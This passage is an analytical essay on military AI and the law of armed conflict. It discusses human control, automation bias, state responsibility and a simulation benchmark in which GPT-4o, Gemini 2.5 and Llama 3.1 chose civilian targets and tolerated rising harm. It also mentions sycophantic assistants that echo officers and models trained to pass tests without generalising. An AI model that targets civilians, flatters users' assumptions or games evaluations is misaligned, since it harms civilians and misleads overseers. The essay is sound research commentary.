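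When Boutin concedes that code may not capture distinction and proportionality, she cites two legal scholars, Marco Sassóli and Ashley Deeks. Neither is simply a sceptic. Sassóli's 2014 article covers the advantages of autonomous weapons as well as the open technical and legal questions. Deeks titled her work *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict: First Steps*, so she presumably does not think the task is hopeless.

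Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, is more discouraging, arguing that following laws is far more demanding than people realise. He names three difficulties for a machine: rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes "global reasoning". The school example shows why each could matter. The ban on attacking civilians is a prohibition, while the duty to take feasible precautions requires effort. "Military use" might mean storing rockets or letting two soldiers shelter from the rain. And almost any fact could be relevant, such as a public holiday that empties the classrooms or a collapsed bridge that leaves the rockets stranded, so a programmer who lists the relevant facts in advance will miss some.

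Others expect AI to make the law itself less vague. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) compares the indeterminate parts of distinction, proportionality and precautions with current technology, and concludes that some of them are likely to become more objective. This is plausible for the factual parts. An officer who now looks at the washing on the line to guess how many people live next door to a target could get a much better estimate from software that combines heat images with phone signals. Even with a perfect count, she would still have to judge whether nine civilian deaths are excessive for destroying six rockets. The sceptics are most convincing about this kind of judgement, so a sensible army would be very reluctant to encode it, but would encode the factual estimates.

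### Why adding a person is not enough

Leaving the comparison to an officer only helps if the officer can make it, and Boutin doubts that this is always the case. In the Asser Institute interview, she described a machine that suggests a decision within five seconds, based on a million data points. Nobody can second-guess such a suggestion, so when the "killer algorithm" flags a spot on the map as a terrorist camp, a person formally makes the decision, but the army has in reality delegated it to the machine.

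Lawyers and engineers call the tendency to follow such recommendations automation bias. Boutin attributes it to operators' lack of any genuine capacity to evaluate the output. Training the officer to be more sceptical would not give her that capacity. She could reject the flag on the school, but she would have no better grounds for rejecting it than for accepting it. She would need something she can check herself, such as the original footage and its date, and enough time to check it.

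Supporters of military AI often reply that the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, who were doctoral researchers on the DILEMA project, think this comparison misleads lawyers, according to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025). In practice people and software work together, which changes how an army selects targets. Suppose the software misjudges five buildings in a hundred and officers working alone misjudge ten. We cannot tell from these figures how many of the software's five mistakes an officer will catch once she has stopped examining buildings herself.

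Language models can cause the reverse problem. Kwik has written about sycophantic military assistants, which tend to agree with their users. The officer already suspects that the crates hold rockets, so if she asks such a model and it agrees, she may mistake its repetition of her view for a second opinion. The Asser Institute reports that Kwik recommends both better design and better training.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state acts only through human beings, so Boutin asks whose conduct contributed to an unlawful strike. If an operator watches the target herself and uses image recognition as an aid, her conduct clearly contributed. If an air defence system fires automatically, the operator may have an abort button but almost no time to use it, so Boutin looks further up the chain of command, to the people who decided to activate the system and set its limits.

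Software that recommends targets falls into a grey area between these two cases. The operator may accept or reject each recommendation, but her control can be superficial. When it is, Boutin thinks it is better to base the state's responsibility on the decision to adopt and deploy the system. The people who made that decision could ask about the system's limits and risks, and could choose where to use it and how much human control to require.

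Some lawyers consider all this unnecessary, because whatever soldiers do in their official capacity counts as conduct of the state, with or without AI. They have a point, since the officer who clicks "approve" is still a soldier on duty, and a court might need nothing more. The same state is responsible under both views, but Boutin's is more useful for preventing the next strike because it leads investigators to the purchasing file and the deployment order, where somebody had a real choice.

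Boutin finds no "responsibility gap" for states, but she acknowledges a problem in criminal law. As she said in the interview, an operator with no real control may lack the intent that a war crime requires. A state might then owe reparation for an attack even though no court could convict anyone for it.

### Control before deployment

Diplomats and campaigners usually respond to these worries by demanding meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it is. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes competing definitions, including one that treats it as a moral imperative to protect human dignity in war.

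Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, also find meaningful human control indeterminate and hard to put into practice. They want a concept that supports existing international law, covers military AI in general rather than only autonomous weapons, and fits with human agency and responsibility. To achieve this, they emphasize the stages before deployment much more and recommend compliance by design. The officer's control therefore depends heavily on people she has never met. If the specification did not require the software to show the date of its footage, she cannot make up for that during an attack.

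Kwik offers a more detailed list in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. His elements include awareness, weaponeering (choosing a suitable weapon and how to use it), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness comes first because it informs the choice of weapon and context. Together, awareness and control of the context make prediction possible. For example, an officer needs to know that the software performs badly in towns before she can sensibly restrict it to open country, and she can know this only if someone has tested it in a town and told her.

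Boutin and Woodcock had already released their chapter in May 2022, according to the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Meaningful Human Control* (2022). In January 2023, they and four colleagues were more critical of meaningful human control in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. They accepted that the concept had helped to frame the first debates on autonomous weapons, but found that it fails to capture how people and AI systems influence each other. They preferred "human agency", which covers how people perceive a situation, set goals, deliberate and decide.

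This shifts the emphasis more than the position, since the chapter already linked control to agency, but it matters in practice. If software shows the officer only the buildings it has flagged, she seems to have control because she can reject any of them. But she may never think of waiting for the lorry to cross empty farmland, because the lorry is not on her screen. An inspector who checked only that the "reject" button worked would miss this limit on her choices.

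The six authors also agreed that armies should not delegate decisions that require human judgement for legal or moral reasons, but they did not list those decisions. Tomasz Zurek signed the statement, although his own model has software apply the proportionality test. He can hold both positions if the software only advises, or if he thinks proportionality is not one of those decisions, but the statement does not settle either point.

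The project's final book is Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh's *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its description calls for both robust frameworks for legal compliance and "clearly articulated normative limitations to the use of AI". A chapter on representing the rules of IHL computationally is subtitled "Issues, Problems, and Controversies".

### When adjusting the software moves the standard

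*Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt compliance by design's apparent assumption that the law stays fixed while developers adjust the software to fit it. Klonowska wrote the thesis within the DILEMA project, with Boutin as a co-supervisor, and interviewed military practitioners from the United States and the Netherlands. Tom van Engers, who helped write the targeting model, sat on her doctoral committee.

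Klonowska found that armies integrate AI slowly and experimentally. Training data rarely match battlefield conditions, so developers keep modifying and retraining their models, and some software engineers do this at the front. She calls this "techno-legal tinkering" because, she argues, it also shapes legal norms. The promise that the next version will be better makes it easier to overlook the flaws in the current one. Users get used to the uncertainty, and commanders' sense of what is reasonable shifts.

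Suppose officers complain that the software misses too many rocket stores. Engineers lower the score at which it flags a building, so it now flags forty buildings a day instead of ten, including more by mistake. Six months later, the officers regard forty as normal. A reviewer who wants to know what a reasonable commander would accept will probably ask those officers. The software could then pass its review partly because working with it has lowered their standards.

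Klonowska also examined attempts to build reasonableness into AI systems. She concludes that they do not make decisions objective, because developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model. Authority over what counts as reasonable also shifts towards those developers. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will make targeting law more objective, at least where the law calls for a value judgement. A score of 0.4 looks more objective than an officer's opinion, but it may rest on the opinions of people who were further from the war and had less legal training.

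One example is the confidence score, a number that many systems attach to each output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. Klonowska reports that armies struggle to interpret these scores, that the scores often frustrate users, and that some armies have experimented with setting a minimum score in advance so that users reject the system less. She warns that a score does not translate directly into doubt in the legal sense. If the officer is in doubt, she must presume that the school is civilian. If the software hides every building that scores below 80%, every identification she sees will look fairly certain, and she may feel less doubt without having learned anything about the school.

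Klonowska notes that AI can analyse the indirect consequences of an attack, which may also raise the standard by widening what a reasonable commander takes into account. If software can show that bombing a substation would cut power to a hospital's water pumps, a commander will find it harder to justify ignoring the pumps.

Klonowska wants commanders to question whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system in the situation they face. This differs from the task Boutin says operators cannot do, because an officer can ask whether anyone has tested the software in a town like the one she is in, or whether engineers changed it last week, without rechecking a million data points. The state has to make sure that she can get an answer. It could also write down its interpretation of the law before engineers retrain a model, and have a lawyer approve any change to a threshold. Otherwise a routine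 software update could change the army's legal policy without anyone deciding to change it.

### Language models in a simulated war

Developers can avoid writing thresholds by asking a language model what to do. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how such models choose targets. He ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations in conflict over several turns. He measured how often the models chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. He also gave the strikes a simulated casualty value, adapted from a measure of civilian casualties in military doctrine.

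All three models broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who asked each model a single legal question would have missed this increase.

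Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Drinkall also used ordinary public versions and does not claim to predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. His method will stay useful for longer than the figures, because an army could run the same simulations on any model before buying it.

Even a perfect score on the benchmark would leave much of the law untested. Strikes on civilian objects can be counted only after someone has labelled the objects, but an officer's main difficulty is having to classify a building such as a school herself. The casualty values measure harm without comparing it with military advantage, so a high value does not prove that an attack was disproportionate. The benchmark is best at catching clear violations, which is still useful because an army should not buy a model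 that commits them.

### What law adds to value alignment

Drinkall calls his benchmark a test of alignment, meaning that it tests whether a system avoids the worst violations of a norm. More generally, value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on the values its makers or users intend. Boutin touches on this problem when she observes that programmers specify the goals and values used to train decision-making systems, and she cites a 2019 paper on alignment by Aliman and Kester.

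Anyone who wants to align a system with values must first decide whose values to use. Law makes that choice much easier. In the 2023 statement, Boutin and her colleagues described international law as a well-established and internationally agreed set of norms that must guide and limit design. Developers can therefore start from those norms without surveying people about whether civilians should be protected. The rules are public, so outsiders can criticise how a developer applied them. They also bind the user. A system aligned only with its user's intentions would help an officer who wanted to bomb the school whether or not it held rockets, while a system built to follow IHL should not.

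States have agreed on the word "excessive" without agreeing on how many civilian deaths it allows. Someone still has to choose an interpretation, so the question of whose values to use remains, though it is narrower. The law also sets only a minimum. A commander may refuse a lawful strike because she cannot accept twenty civilian deaths, and software designed only to comply with the law gives her no reason to refuse.

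Legal rules do not solve the technical part of alignment either. A model that has learned to detect lorries instead of military buildings has the same fault whether its makers wanted it to follow a treaty or a company's principles. A model may also behave well in tests but badly in a situation nobody foresaw, which is a particular danger in war.

Developers might try to prepare a model for new situations by teaching it why IHL protects a school, as well as showing it thousands of labelled examples. A model that had learned the reason might correctly treat a classroom in a tent as civilian, even if its training data contained no tents. But a model might learn to state the reason without acting on it, so testers would have to try the model in situations its training did not cover.

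A good benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence if developers trained the model on the same kind of test. A company could train a model on simulations like Drinkall's until it never chose a civilian target in them, and still know very little about what the model would do in a real town. The disagreement among the ten officers would remain even if a model had learned the reasons for proportionality.

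Alignment researchers try to change how a system behaves, whereas the duty Boutin describes falls on the state. The state can meet it by giving the software a narrower task or not using it at all, even if alignment remains unsolved. Boutin also considers a future AI so independent that no human conduct explains what it does. Lawyers could treat it as an agent acting on the state's instructions, which would keep the state responsible even if the AI exceeded those instructions. She finds this problematic because it implies that a machine can be an independent agent, and she would rather preserve the human role. On her account, careful training may show that a ministry took its design duty seriously, but it could not hand its legal obligations to the model, however well the model had learned them.
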